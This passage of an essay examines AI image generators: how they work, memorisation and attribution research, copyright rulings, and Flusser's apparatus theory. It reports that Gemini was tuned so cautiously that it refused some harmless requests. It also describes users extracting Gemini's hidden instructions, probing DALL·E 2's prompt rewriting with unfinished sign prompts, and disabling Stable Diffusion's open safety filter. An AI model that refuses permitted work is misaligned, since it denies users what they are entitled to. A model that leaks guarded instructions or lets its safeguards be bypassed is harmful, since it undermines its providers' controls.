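Here $\hat\varepsilon$ is the prediction the generator uses, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, and $w$ is the *guidance scale*. With $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, with $w=1$ the generator uses the ordinary prediction for that prompt, and larger values exaggerate what the prompt changes. If the network predicts 0.2 for some number without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5, Stable Diffusion's usual setting, gives 0.95. A guided picture therefore exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures with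 captions about flooded streets from other pictures, so it is not a fair sample of the flooded streets in the training set.

The starting noise comes from a single number, the *seed*. Anyone who knows the seed, the prompt, the model version and the settings can run the program again and get practically the same picture, which is a good check on how the file was generated.

Many newer generators use *flow matching* instead. In its common form, rectified flow, the program mixes the picture $z_0$ and noise $\varepsilon$ along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\varepsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The network learns the direction from picture to noise, $\varepsilon-z_0$, and the generator follows it backwards. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) classes FLUX.2, from the German company Black Forest Labs, as a rectified-flow model. Stable Diffusion's first versions used a U-Net, a network that processes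 the grid at several resolutions, while many successors use transformers, the architecture behind language models.

Image generators have also grown. *Flusser et l'IA générative*, by Jely, compares Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had under a billion weights in 2022, with FLUX.2, which had 32 billion in 2025. Jely adds that Black Forest Labs replaced the text encoder between its first and second models, after developers had found by trial and error that encoders trained on images as well as text follow prompts more precisely. For Jely, this shows that even the makers cannot say exactly what happens at each stage.

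Some generators represent an image as a sequence of tokens from a learned codebook and predict them one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. OpenAI said the image generation it added to GPT-4o in 2025 works this way. The choice of method affects speed, quality and how well the picture matches the prompt. But unless a user or a search tool supplies a reference picture, all these systems generate from their weights without looking anything up.

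### Twenty-two bytes per picture

One might suspect that the model has simply stored the pictures. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give Stable Diffusion's size as 890 million weights and its training set as 160 million images. At four bytes per weight, the sum is:

- 890 million weights × 4 bytes = 3.56 billion bytes
- 3.56 billion bytes ÷ 160 million images = about 22 bytes per image

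The model has about 22 bytes for each training picture, slightly too few to store the words "a flooded street at dusk". An uncompressed picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes up 786,432 bytes, so the model would have to compress each one by a factor of about 35,000 to store it. If every entry in LAION-5B is counted, the model has less than one byte per entry. FLUX.2 is larger, at 64 billion bytes with two bytes per weight. If it had learned from only 160 million pictures, it would have 400 bytes for each, enough for a blurred thumbnail at best.

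This rules out storing a usable copy of every training picture, but the model could still store copies of a few. A hundred pictures of 100 kilobytes each would take up about 0.3 per cent of the space in Stable Diffusion's weights.

The training loss even favours copying, because a network that minimised it perfectly on a finite set of pictures would always lead the generator back to one of them. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied why this rarely happens in practice. They trained small models on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance from the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. The models began to produce good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later for larger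 sets, after roughly 300 steps per training picture, so developers with a big collection can stop training long before copying begins.

Models with larger sets copied later even when they had been shown each face just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole set at every step, and the delay was the same. Their pictures were tiny, so the figure of 300 probably doesn't carry over to Stable Diffusion. Still, the pattern helps to explain why a big collection gives some protection even when a model has room to memorise.

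### Pictures that a model can reproduce

Carlini and colleagues searched for copies of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set, which they thought the model was most likely to reproduce. They generated 500 images from each picture's caption, 175 million in all. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected that the model had memorised a picture and compared the images with the training set.

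"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" found 94 generated pictures that met a strict numerical test for copying, and 109 when pictures were also judged by eye. More than half were photographs of a recognisable person, and most of the others showed products, logos or posters. The prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, produced an almost exact copy of a portrait from Wikipedia.

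The 109 copies extracted using 350,000 captions amount to a rate of about 0.03 per cent, and ordinary prompts should produce copies less often than captions deliberately taken from heavily duplicated pictures. But the definition of a copy was narrow. It excluded a recognisable generated portrait of Barack Obama because no single training photograph was close enough to it. Most of the extracted pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the training set, and *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, reports that removing duplicates reduces memorisation.

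Duplication is only part of the explanation. Google's larger model Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated pictures that the researchers tried, but also 3 of 500 unusual pictures that occurred only once in its training set. A similar search among 10,000 unusual pictures found none that Stable Diffusion reproduced. Readers cannot check the Imagen result because Google had not published the training set and the researchers could not show the matching pictures.

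Later work got copies out of Stable Diffusion without captions or access to the training set. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes using the model to add noise to a picture and remove it thousands of times, with an empty prompt. The process sometimes settled on one scene and stayed there. Two of these scenes were living rooms, one with a yellow chair and one with a white sofa, which online shops use as templates to display artworks. The room stayed the same while the art on the wall kept changing. The rooms' sources couldn't be identified from the weights alone. Sharma and Martiniani found the templates by reverse image search, and earlier researchers had already traced both scenes to duplicates in LAION.

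They also tried the prompt "Abbey Road album cover". The model produced something like the cover, with slight variations from round to round. When they removed the prompt, the resemblance disappeared within a few rounds. At least by this test, the model had learned what the cover looks like without storing a copy.

There may be no sharp boundary between the two cases. *From Gist to Verbatim* made models memorise a single picture and recorded what appeared first. In FLUX.2, a person's identity and pose emerged before the exact appearance of the training image, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a video model also went through a stage of capturing the gist. This suggests that a generated picture could take its subject and composition from one photograph without being detected by any test for near-identical copies.

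### What attribution methods estimate

When no training picture closely matches an output, *data attribution* methods can still score each training picture for its influence on that output. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of training pictures as influential if a model retrained without them would lose its ability to generate the output.

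This definition is sensible, but it gives odd results for single pictures. Suppose the training set contains a thousand similar photographs of floods in Venice. The model would do just as well if any one of them were removed, so each has almost no influence, but it could not draw a flooded Venice if all thousand were removed. Researchers therefore remove hundreds or thousands of pictures at once, which measures the influence of the group but not how much each picture contributed.

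*Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) states that no method exists for finding the true set of training pictures behind an output. As a partial substitute, it generates images influenced by one known picture and checks whether an attribution method ranks that picture above random others. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024), by largely the same team, instead ran the full, compute-intensive test of retraining models without the top-ranked pictures.

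The method in that paper makes a model unlearn the generated picture, then looks for training pictures that the model has become worse at reconstructing. Wang and colleagues improved the method, but it still took more than two hours per picture, compared with 21.5 seconds to generate one. They then trained a faster system that imitates its rankings and takes about 19 milliseconds. To compare methods, they used 110 pictures generated by a model trained on 100,000 captioned photographs. They removed the top-ranked photographs, retrained the model from scratch, and generated each picture again from the same starting noise. The table gives the similarity between the old and new pictures, with a maximum of 1. A lower figure means the removed photographs mattered more.

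| Photographs removed | Chosen at random | Closest in appearance (DINO image features) | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.786 | 0.741 | 0.737 | 0.715 |
| 1,000 | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.705 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.785 | 0.627 | 0.605 | 0.580 |

Retraining changes the pictures somewhat whichever photographs are removed, so even random removal gives about 0.79. The slow method clearly finds photographs that matter, but a simple search for similar-looking photographs does almost as well as the fast method. The effect also keeps growing as the researchers remove thousands more. In this model, the influence on a typical picture seems to be spread over many photographs.

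Newer methods do better on small collections. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) estimate how much the network's predictions around a generated picture would shift if one training picture were missing. To test the method, they took the 2 per cent of training pictures ranked highest for each of a set of outputs, removed them all together and retrained the network. A score of 0.5 means this changed the outputs no more than random removal did, and 1 means the two kinds of removal could be told apart perfectly. The method scored 0.84 on small photographs of objects and animals, 0.89 on artworks and 0.78 on captioned photographs. Ranking by general resemblance, using CLIP, scored 0.61, 0.59 and 0.70 respectively.

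Flow-matching models present much the same difficulty. In *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models*, Briq (2026) traced outputs to whole clusters of training pictures and checked the results by retraining without one cluster at a time. Matching pictures by content proved hard to outperform. Liu and colleagues warn that their scores alone do not establish copying or a right to payment. That seems right, since the scores pass tests only on large groups.

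### What developers have to disclose

Most commercial developers publish neither the weights nor the training set, so outsiders can't run these tests. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, including large image generators, to publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template has fields for naming large public datasets, describing private ones in general terms, and listing the web domains from which the provider took the most material, which for larger companies means the top 10 per cent of domains.

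A photographer could learn from such a summary that a developer had collected material from the site that hosts their portfolio. But the summary doesn't list individual works, so the photographer couldn't tell from it whether a particular photograph was collected. It also isn't meant to explain any particular output.

Voluntary disclosure is patchy. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile, gave companies an average of about 40 points out of 100 in 2025. The average was 58 the year before, but the questions had changed. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, tied with xAI for last place at 14 points. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

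### Courts disagree about what a model contains

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London. According to the case summary in Hogan Lovells' *United Kingdom*, Getty had accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped its claims about training and outputs. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK.

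In November 2025 the High Court decided that Stability AI's model was not an infringing copy. TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge accepted that an infringing article can be intangible, but not that a model that does not store or reproduce the works is one. Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes the judge's finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the court reached this decision even though it saw evidence that Getty's pictures had been used in training, probably in the United States, and internal exchanges at Stability about the prevalence of Getty watermarks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* says that Getty was due to challenge the decision in the Court of Appeal in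 November 2026.

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court took the opposite view in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI. ChatGPT could repeat the lyrics of nine German songs almost word for word, and the court concluded that the model's weights contained reproductions of them. In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose software generates music. *KI und Urheberrechte*, in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, reports that Suno lost on most points. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court compared the model with JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work imperfectly, and treated memorisation in the model as a reproduction in its own right.

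The comparison works for a song that the model can play back, but it works badly for Stable Diffusion's training set as a whole. A person can open every picture in a folder of JPEGs, while nobody can recover more than a tiny fraction of the 160 million training pictures from the weights. Whether a model contains a work therefore depends on the work. Anyone who can generate the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz by typing her name has good reason to say that the model contains it, but has no such reason for most other pictures in the set. The London judge's "never" is hard to reconcile with the portrait unless "contain" requires a separate, identifiable file.

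Courts can also consider a model's outputs without examining its weights. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing responses from its Gemini chatbot.

### Tracing a picture from Stable Diffusion

Suppose the picture of the flooded street came from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and its maker shares the prompt, seed and settings. An investigator can run the model again, get the same picture and so confirm that the model made it. Tracing the picture to its sources is harder, even though Stable Diffusion v1.4 is about as open as any widely used image generator has been.

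The public training data are incomplete. LAION-5B is a list of web addresses, and some of the pictures are no longer online. LAION withdrew the whole list in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that it included links to child sexual abuse images, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Stable Diffusion also relies on OpenAI's CLIP text encoder. OpenAI released the encoder but not the 400 million captioned pictures it learned from, so Stable Diffusion's response to the word "flooded" depends partly on pictures that nobody outside OpenAI can examine.

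The investigator could use what remains to search for a near-copy. Finding one, as happened with the portrait of Lotz, would be strong evidence of a source. Usually the search would return many photographs of wet streets, some quite similar to the generated image, but similarity alone doesn't show that the model would have drawn a different street without them.

Wang and colleagues applied their attribution method to this model. They couldn't check the results by retraining, because training even one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars, according to Nasr and colleagues. Running their slow method on the full collection was also too expensive. For each generated picture, they instead took the 100,000 nearest candidates from LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller list than the one behind v1.4, and ranked them with the slow method. They then tested whether the fast method gave a similar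 ranking, so a good result shows only that the two estimates agree.

The rankings were also puzzling. On the smaller model, after Wang and colleagues tuned image features for the task, those features predicted the slow method's ranking better than captions did. On Stable Diffusion, the prediction was poor without captions. Captions may matter more in a model trained on so much more text, or the slow method may overrate the influence of pictures with similarly worded captions. Nobody can tell which without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues also point out that their fast method preserves only the order of the pictures, so the top one might account for a tenth of the result or a millionth.

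Stability AI has removed much of the secrecy around Flusser's black box by publishing the weights, but the complexity that he blamed in the Portuguese version is still there.

An investigator has a better chance of finding out whether a given photograph was in the training set at all. Copyright owners have based legal claims on the use of their work in training. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a lawsuit in which the photography company Evox Productions alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used at least 100,000 of its car pictures for training. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't link those photographs to any particular output.

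## Is an image generator an apparatus in Flusser's sense?

An image generator easily meets Flusser's definition of an apparatus, since it runs a program, produces symbols and limits what its user can do. Park, in *Humanization of Objects and Objectification of Humans*, quotes a passage from Flusser's 1983 photography book that applies the term "artificial intelligence" to every apparatus, including the camera, on the grounds that they all calculate. The passage is weaker support than it seems because, according to Lenot's *Introduction* to a 2026 issue of Flusser Studies on AI, Flusser often meant little more by the term than computers or spelling machines. Whether Flusser's concept of an apparatus is useful here depends on the claims he attached to it, especially that users only choose among possibilities already in the program and that automatic images tend to repeat themselves.

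### Counting the pictures in a program

Tratnik, in *Flusser on Artificial Intelligence*, puts the case for calling a generator an apparatus in its simplest form. The program allows a finite though vast set of results, and users who think they have invented a picture have only realised one of them. For Stable Diffusion, one can estimate how big the set is. Its text encoder reads at most 75 pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and many interfaces choose the seed from about 4.3 billion numbers. With all other settings fixed, the number of combinations is:

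$$49{,}000^{75}\times 4.3\times 10^{9}\approx 10^{361}$$

John Hilliard took all seventy exposures that his camera allowed, but nobody will ever look at more than a speck of this set.

Flusser's account fits an image generator better than it fits a camera, but only when the user supplies just a text prompt. A photograph depends on the camera's settings, but also on the scene in front of the lens, which no manufacturer supplied. With a text prompt, the model, prompt, seed and settings determine almost everything in the image. Many generators also accept a reference picture, and a user who uploads a photograph of their own street adds something that the generator's makers did not supply.

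Tratnik then argues that generators are not truly creative, using a distinction from Flusser's essays for the magazine *Artforum* between "true" creativity, which brings about something radically new, and "variational" creativity, which recombines what already exists. The size of the program can't settle this, because a novelist also picks one sequence of letters from a finite set, and nobody thinks less of a novel for that. If generators only produce variations, it must be because of which pictures they make likely.

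The generator also looks like a black box, since the user sees a prompt go in and a picture come out. Andreas Müller-Pohle, the publisher who first suggested the photography book to Flusser, thinks it is a new kind of black box. In *Artificially Intelligent Image World*, he writes that people with technical knowledge could understand a camera, and at least programmers could understand a computer. He calls AI a "super black box" because its creators no longer fully understand how or why it works. In a later book, quoted by Lenot, he adds that its processes are unpredictable as well as hidden. They are unpredictable only to a user whose interface doesn't show the seed, since anyone who has the seed can repeat the picture.

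In *The Destiny of the Technical Image*, Kerinska calls a model's latent space an expanded version of Flusser's program and argues that its opacity differs in kind from the camera's. Early photographers could in principle follow the light through the lens to the plate, and the makers of computer graphics could inspect their geometry. Kerinska argues that a neural network's weights, by contrast, match no categories that people can read, so nobody can recover why a prompt led to a picture. That last claim is too strong, because researchers can plot which words of a prompt most affected each part of a picture and can find the sources of some near-copies. But neither such a plot nor any existing manual explains why the water in a flooded street came out brown.

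### Gemini's soldiers

Some of what happens inside the black box is far easier to understand than a neural network, but providers don't show it to users. In February 2024, when people asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, some of the pictures showed Black or Asian soldiers. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

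Raghavan's post did not specify where in the system this tuning took place. Users got Gemini to print what looked like its instructions to add words for gender and ethnicity whenever the user had left them out, and not to reveal the guidelines. This is weak evidence by itself, because chatbots can invent instructions, but it fits the pictures well.

There is better evidence that OpenAI rewrote users' prompts. In July 2022 the company announced a change to its image generator DALL·E 2, made "at the system level", that would vary the people in its pictures more when the prompt did not mention race or gender. To find out how it worked, users entered prompts that described a person holding a sign and ended with the words "that says". Some of the signs showed words such as "black" or "female", which suggested that the system had been adding them to the end of the prompt. With DALL·E 3, in 2023,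 OpenAI's programming interface returned the revised prompt to software developers along with the picture.

Providers also use filters, which can block a prompt or a finished picture. The software released with Stable Diffusion checked its pictures for sexual content and blanked the ones it flagged. Because the code was public, users could find the filter and switch it off.

This supports Flusser's idea that there are further programs behind the program, since the prompt that reached the model had other authors besides the person who typed "German soldier". But it counts against his advice to ignore who owns an apparatus, because Google's managers chose the tuning and turned the feature off within days when the results embarrassed them.

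This part of the black box was secret but simple. If the printed instructions were genuine, anyone could have understood them in a minute, so publishing them would have completely whitened this part of the box.

### A program that nobody wrote

Chefalo and Aubry argue in *After Technical Images* that generated pictures fall outside the triangle of program, apparatus and human on which Flusser's theory rests. They sort ways of making images by their relation to the human body. Drawing works through the body itself. A camera extends the body, but the photographer still has to stand somewhere and look. The 2019 image of a black hole, which combined data from radio telescopes around the world, shows something no human could have seen. They call generated pictures "incorporeal". These pictures don't record a scene, so nobody has to be present at one, and a generated house is not any particular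 house.

The observation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because Flusser never made a scene part of the definition. He included computer images in his 1985 book and described technical images in general as computations of concepts, which fits a generated house rather well. The objection does apply to his description of the photographer, who walks around a subject looking for a viewpoint, since the person typing a prompt does nothing like that. But there is still a human in the triangle, who types, looks at the result, and tries again. Chefalo and Aubry seem to have partly reversed their position. Their later essay, *The Non-Deterministic Apparatus*, treats the model as a black box with its own program, made up of "textual-statistical constraints", and describes an apparatus that has expanded.

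A more serious difference is that the generator's program is statistical. Engineers decided which exposures Hilliard's camera would allow, but nobody at Stability AI decided what a lighthouse should look like. The company chose the network's design and the training set, and the typical lighthouse resulted from whatever other people had posted. Nacif notes in *The Generative AI Factory* that the largest sources of LAION-5B include Shopify, eBay and Pinterest, and that many captions are short texts written to rank well in search engines. If a critic asks who programmed the generator, as Flusser recommends, part of the answer is merchants who were advertising their products.

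This undermines the method Flusser proposed for decoding photographs, in which a critic compares the photographer's intentions with those built into the camera. Many features of a generated picture come from regularities in what people happened to upload, not from any intention built into the program. A critic can still ask why the company chose that training set and how it changed the model afterwards, but can't assume that every stormy sky reflects someone's decision.

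Tratnik raises another difficulty in passing, writing that Flusser's machine "does not learn" and merely executes its program. This may seem to exclude image generators, since they are produced by learning. But training ends before ordinary users get the model, and the released weights stay fixed until the provider replaces them. In use, the model executes a program as a camera does. Flusser's theory also included learning, but by the photographic industry, which studied its customers, and not by the camera.

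Park calls AI an apparatus and thinks that people who use it start to break their thoughts into prompts and their judgments into comparisons of options. But Park accuses Flusser of "excessive theoretical ambition" for claiming that everything people living among photographs think and do can be reduced to the photographs they have seen. The criticism is fair, because Flusser's claim would imply that someone who has typed prompts all morning has no thoughts that the generator did not supply, and nothing about how generators work supports this.

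Park also finds the concept of an apparatus unclear. Flusser says that machines do labour and apparatuses produce information, but he also describes "intelligent tools" that do labour according to a program. Park asks whether a self-driving car would count. This problem doesn't arise for image generators, which plainly produce symbols. But the concept is broad enough to include a camera, a word processor and possibly a car, so calling something an apparatus explains little about it and can't replace a description of how it works.

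### Lemons, oranges and photographs

Calling generated pictures technical images leaves open whether they are also photographs. Joan Fontcuberta, a Spanish photographer and artist, argued in *Immagini Latenti*, a book published in Italy in March 2026, that they can be called "algorithmic photography". The artists Boris Eldagsen and Miles Astray replied in April. Eldagsen had won a prize at the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards with an AI-generated picture and turned it down. Astray had won a prize in the AI category of a 2024 competition with a real photograph of a flamingo, which the organisers then disqualified. *A Necessary Critique of Fontcuberta’s Algorithmic Photography* quotes long passages from the book, which Eldagsen and Astray translated with AI tools, and answers each passage separately.

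Fontcuberta compares photography to a lemon tree that began to bear oranges after twenty-five years, probably because someone had grafted it. He grants that cameras and generators work differently, but argues that because generators were trained on billions of photographs, their pictures have "photographic DNA" and could count as second-generation photographs. He also points out that when digital cameras arrived, people simply began to say "analogue" and "digital" photography, with no terrible consequences.

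Eldagsen replies that a photograph begins with light from a real thing, which is why people accept it as evidence. A model takes the style of photographs without that connection. By Fontcuberta's reasoning, a photorealistic painting would be "acrylic photography". Eldagsen prefers "promptography", which would cover everything made with a prompt, including text and sound. Astray argues that the move from film to digital sensors changed how cameras stored light, while generators don't record any light from the scene they depict.

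Fontcuberta's argument from descent applies too widely. Stable Diffusion also learned from paintings, so by the same reasoning the picture it makes for "an oil painting of a lighthouse" would be a second-generation painting, and few people would call it a painting without qualification. Müller-Pohle had made the shortest version of this objection in 2023, writing that "even a correct attribute cannot save a false noun". On the other side of the debate, Eldagsen wrongly describes latent space as consisting of the training data. It does not contain the training pictures, apart from the few that a model has memorised.

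Fontcuberta has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the name. In The Brooklyn Rail's *Coming Out of the Dark* (2024), he wrote that a picture gets its documentary status from its use and context, not from the procedure that made it. He argued that people had trusted photographs as an act of faith, and that generated pictures usefully remind them to doubt. Flusser also thought that people trusted photographs for bad reasons. But use and context aren't enough to make a picture documentary. If an editor prints a generated picture of a flood on the front page with a caption and a date, it has the context of a news photograph, although no camera was there. The procedure determines whether the picture would have shown a dry street if the street had been dry.

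Zylinska is closer to Fontcuberta than to his critics. In Zylinska's account, generated pictures are the latest stage in the development of photography, after analogue, digital and networked images, because the models learn mostly from photographs and are meant to produce pictures that resemble them. This is a useful way to tell the history of how people see, but it would not work for sorting files on a picture desk, where the editor needs a separate word for pictures taken with a camera.

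### Samsung's moon

Eldagsen's test, whether light from a real thing began the picture, gives a clear answer for Hilliard's camera and for Stable Diffusion but is less helpful for a phone. In March 2023 a Reddit user called ibreakphotos shrank a picture of the moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it, displayed it on a monitor, and photographed the monitor from across a dark room with a Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra. The phone's photograph showed craters that were missing from the blurred picture. The user then put one grey square on the moon's disc and another on the black sky beside it. The phone gave the square on the disc a moon-like texture and left the other plain.

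Samsung published its own account a few days later. When the zoom is high enough, a feature called Scene Optimizer checks for the moon using a model trained on pictures of the moon's phases. The phone then lowers the brightness, keeps the focus steady and merges more than ten frames. The last step, a "detail enhancement engine", also uses deep learning. Samsung has told journalists that it does not overlay any image on the photograph, and its account mentions no stored picture of the moon.

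*The Non-Deterministic Apparatus* describes the process differently, as an artificial moon superimposed on the photograph, and concludes that owners of a recent Galaxy phone can no longer photograph the real moon. Samsung denies superimposing a moon, and the Reddit tests don't prove that it does, because a network can draw craters without pasting in a finished moon. The conclusion is wrong as stated, because owners can switch Scene Optimizer off, as the essay acknowledges in a footnote. It is still a fair point that most people probably leave it on.

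But Samsung's word "enhancement" obscures where the detail came from. The monitor did not show the craters, so the light that reached the phone can't have carried them. The detail must have come from what the network had learned from other pictures of the moon. Samsung more or less acknowledged the weakness when it promised to reduce "potential confusion" between the real moon and an image of it.

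The trick works well because nearly the same side of the moon always faces the earth, so a network that fills in the familiar craters will usually be right. The picture is fairly accurate about the moon but shows more detail than the phone recorded. The same treatment would be far more dangerous for a number plate or a distant face, because filling in typical details would give the wrong plate or the wrong person.

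The phone is the most interesting case for Flusser's theory because its owner does everything a photographer does. They go outside, point the camera at something that exists, and press the button, but the camera's program now also draws on training data. Calling the whole picture either a photograph or synthetic would be misleading, because the moon's position above the roof came from the scene while some of its craters came from the training set, and nothing in the picture shows which details came from which source.

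### Are automatic images redundant?

In 2023 Müller-Pohle looked through channels of AI-generated pictures and found horses running through living rooms, dogs as big as elephants and athletic super-bodies, all of it "uniform and redundant". This is an impression and not a measurement, but it agrees with a central claim of Flusser's. He held that an image is informative in so far as it is improbable, and that an apparatus running by itself turns out what its program makes likely. Information theory measures improbability in bits:

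$$I=-\log_2 p$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an outcome and $I$ is the information it carries. A fair coin toss carries one bit. Suppose nine out of ten pictures generated for the prompt "a lighthouse" show a storm. The weather in a stormy picture then carries 0.15 bits, while the weather in a calm one carries 3.3.

The answer depends on what counts as an outcome. If it is the exact picture, and each of 4.3 billion seeds gives a different one, every picture of a lighthouse carries 32 bits, whatever weather it shows. A 512 by 512 picture of pure static carries about 6.3 million bits if each of its 786,432 colour values is equally likely to be any of 256 numbers, yet it would not interest viewers. Flusser's claim is therefore false for exact pictures. It becomes interesting if the outcomes are features that people notice, such as subject, composition and light.

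It also matters whose probabilities they are. Kerinska writes that generated pictures are entirely predictable for the system and yet surprise people, for a reason that "escapes us". The reason is not very mysterious. A viewer doesn't know the model's probabilities, so a picture that the model produces all the time can surprise somebody who has never used it. (Kerinska also turns Flusser's definition round at one point, describing information as a probable situation within a program, where he has an improbable one.)

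The best test so far comes from Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous Language-Image Generation Loops Converge to Generic Visual Motifs*. They connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. They ran the loop 700 times for 100 rounds each, with varied starting prompts and seven randomness settings. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal, and ended with a formal interior with nobody in it.

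The other runs also drifted towards generic scenes, whatever the starting prompt and level of randomness. The researchers sorted these scenes into twelve dominant motifs, including lighthouses, cities at night, grand interiors and rustic buildings, and called the result "visual elevator music". Using other models did not prevent the drift. By the formula, it would take 3.6 bits to tell apart twelve equally common motifs, compared with 6.6 bits for a hundred different scenes.

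This supports Flusser on automation, since nobody intervened once a run had started. It is weaker evidence about how people use generators, because a person who gets a fifth empty drawing room can type something else, which the loop could not do. Each description also left out most of the picture, and people lose detail in a similar way when they retell things. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had volunteers reproduce stories and drawings in a chain, each working from the previous person's version, and the results also became more conventional. So the drift may partly come from repeated retelling. Still, the final images reflect what the models had learned, and the guidance scale pushes single pictures in a similar direction by exaggerating whatever is typical of the prompt.

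Redundancy in this sense has little to do with whether a picture is good evidence. A photograph of an ordinary dry street is very predictable, but it may be what an insurer needs to reject a claim for flood damage. A generated picture of the same street under water, with a cow on a balcony, is highly improbable but gives the insurer no evidence of what happened. Flusser's measure ranks the second picture higher because it measures novelty, though he sometimes writes as if it measured knowledge.

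### Playing against the generator

Flusser ends the photography book with experimental photographers who try to make the camera produce something that is not in its program. He calls this playing against the apparatus and considers it the only freedom left in a world of apparatuses. Nobody can literally do this by typing prompts, since any picture the generator produces was already possible within its program. The idea makes more sense in terms of probability. An artist can search for results that the program makes very unlikely, or change the program.

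The French photographer Lionel Bayol-Thémines does some of both. According to Lenot, he repeats carefully worded prompts until an aberrant picture appears, and runs the models on a local computer to avoid the constraints of online services. Repeating prompts is slow when strange pictures are rare, and the finished work doesn't show the rejected ones. Running the model locally removes the provider's filters and instructions, but not the tendencies in the model's weights.

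Other artists try to make those tendencies visible. Achim Mohné fed the 1812 Grimm text of *Little Red Riding Hood* to a video generator, section by section, and got soft light, forest gloom and idealised figures. Lenot takes this as a sign that the look of 19th-century illustration is a baseline in the model. The evidence is thin, because a fairy tale is likely to produce fairy-tale pictures anyway. A text that suggests no style would be a better test. Nouf Aljowaysir worked on the training material instead, using AI to cut orientalist figures out of Western photographs of the Arab world. The gaps show how much of the record consisted of such figures, which no single generated picture could do.

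Mistakes were once the easiest way to play against an image generator. Flusser wrote, in a passage that Tratnik quotes, that new information "comes about by mistake", and early generators made many mistakes. In October 2023, when generators were notorious for drawing hands with too many fingers, Zylinska gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "fingers kissing" and made a triptych from the results. Zylinska argued that critics who only complained about such errors assumed a generator's purpose was to make more of what already exists, and that the malformed bodies could also loosen fixed ideas of what bodies look like and do. But Zylinska also expected companies to treat the errors as glitches and fix them with more data. Newer generators do draw hands much better, which leaves fewer faults for anyone who wants to play against the apparatus this way.

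Kerinska mentions a more durable option in a footnote. An artist who develops their own algorithm and trains it on their own pictures would become the programmer of those pictures. This option has much the same limit as Aïm Deüelle Lüski's handmade cameras, since an artist with a few thousand pictures will usually have to start from a model that somebody else trained on many more. The easiest way to find out what a program does may be the one DALL·E 2's users tried, which was to enter a prompt that left a sign's wording unfinished. They weren't making art, but the few words that appeared on the sign revealed more about a hidden program than most of the strange pictures have.

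### Video, voices and text

The concept extends to generated video without much change, since a user still chooses among possibilities in a trained program and the scene need not exist. Park doubts that moving pictures, which viewers see as a continuous flow, could break up people's thinking as Flusser believed, but this objection concerns Flusser's psychology, not the classification. A cloned voice is a mixed case like the phone. The model usually needs a recording of the person it imitates, so something of that person enters the box, although they may never have spoken the words that come out. Text fits only half of the theory. A language model is an apparatus by Flusser's definition, and Lenot reports that he wrote about automatic processes that put together grammatical sentences approximating meaning. But the model's output is a line and not a surface. Few readers take a paragraph for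 a window on the world, so the illusion that Flusser thought photographs create has to work differently for text, for example through a reader's belief that somebody meant what the paragraph says.

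## Can the origin of a picture be recorded and checked?

A viewer may be unable to tell from the scene in a picture, such as a flooded street, whether a camera or a generator made it, and so needs other evidence. The camera or generator can attach a signed statement, called a *provenance record*, to the file. A generator can also hide a signal, called a *watermark*, in the pixels. If a picture has neither, a classifier can guess its origin from the pixels, but with a greater risk of error.

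The leading standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded in 2021. It calls the records Content Credentials. The standard is open, free to use and voluntary, although some laws now require AI companies to do something very similar.

### How a camera signs a photograph

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera's software builds the record in five steps:

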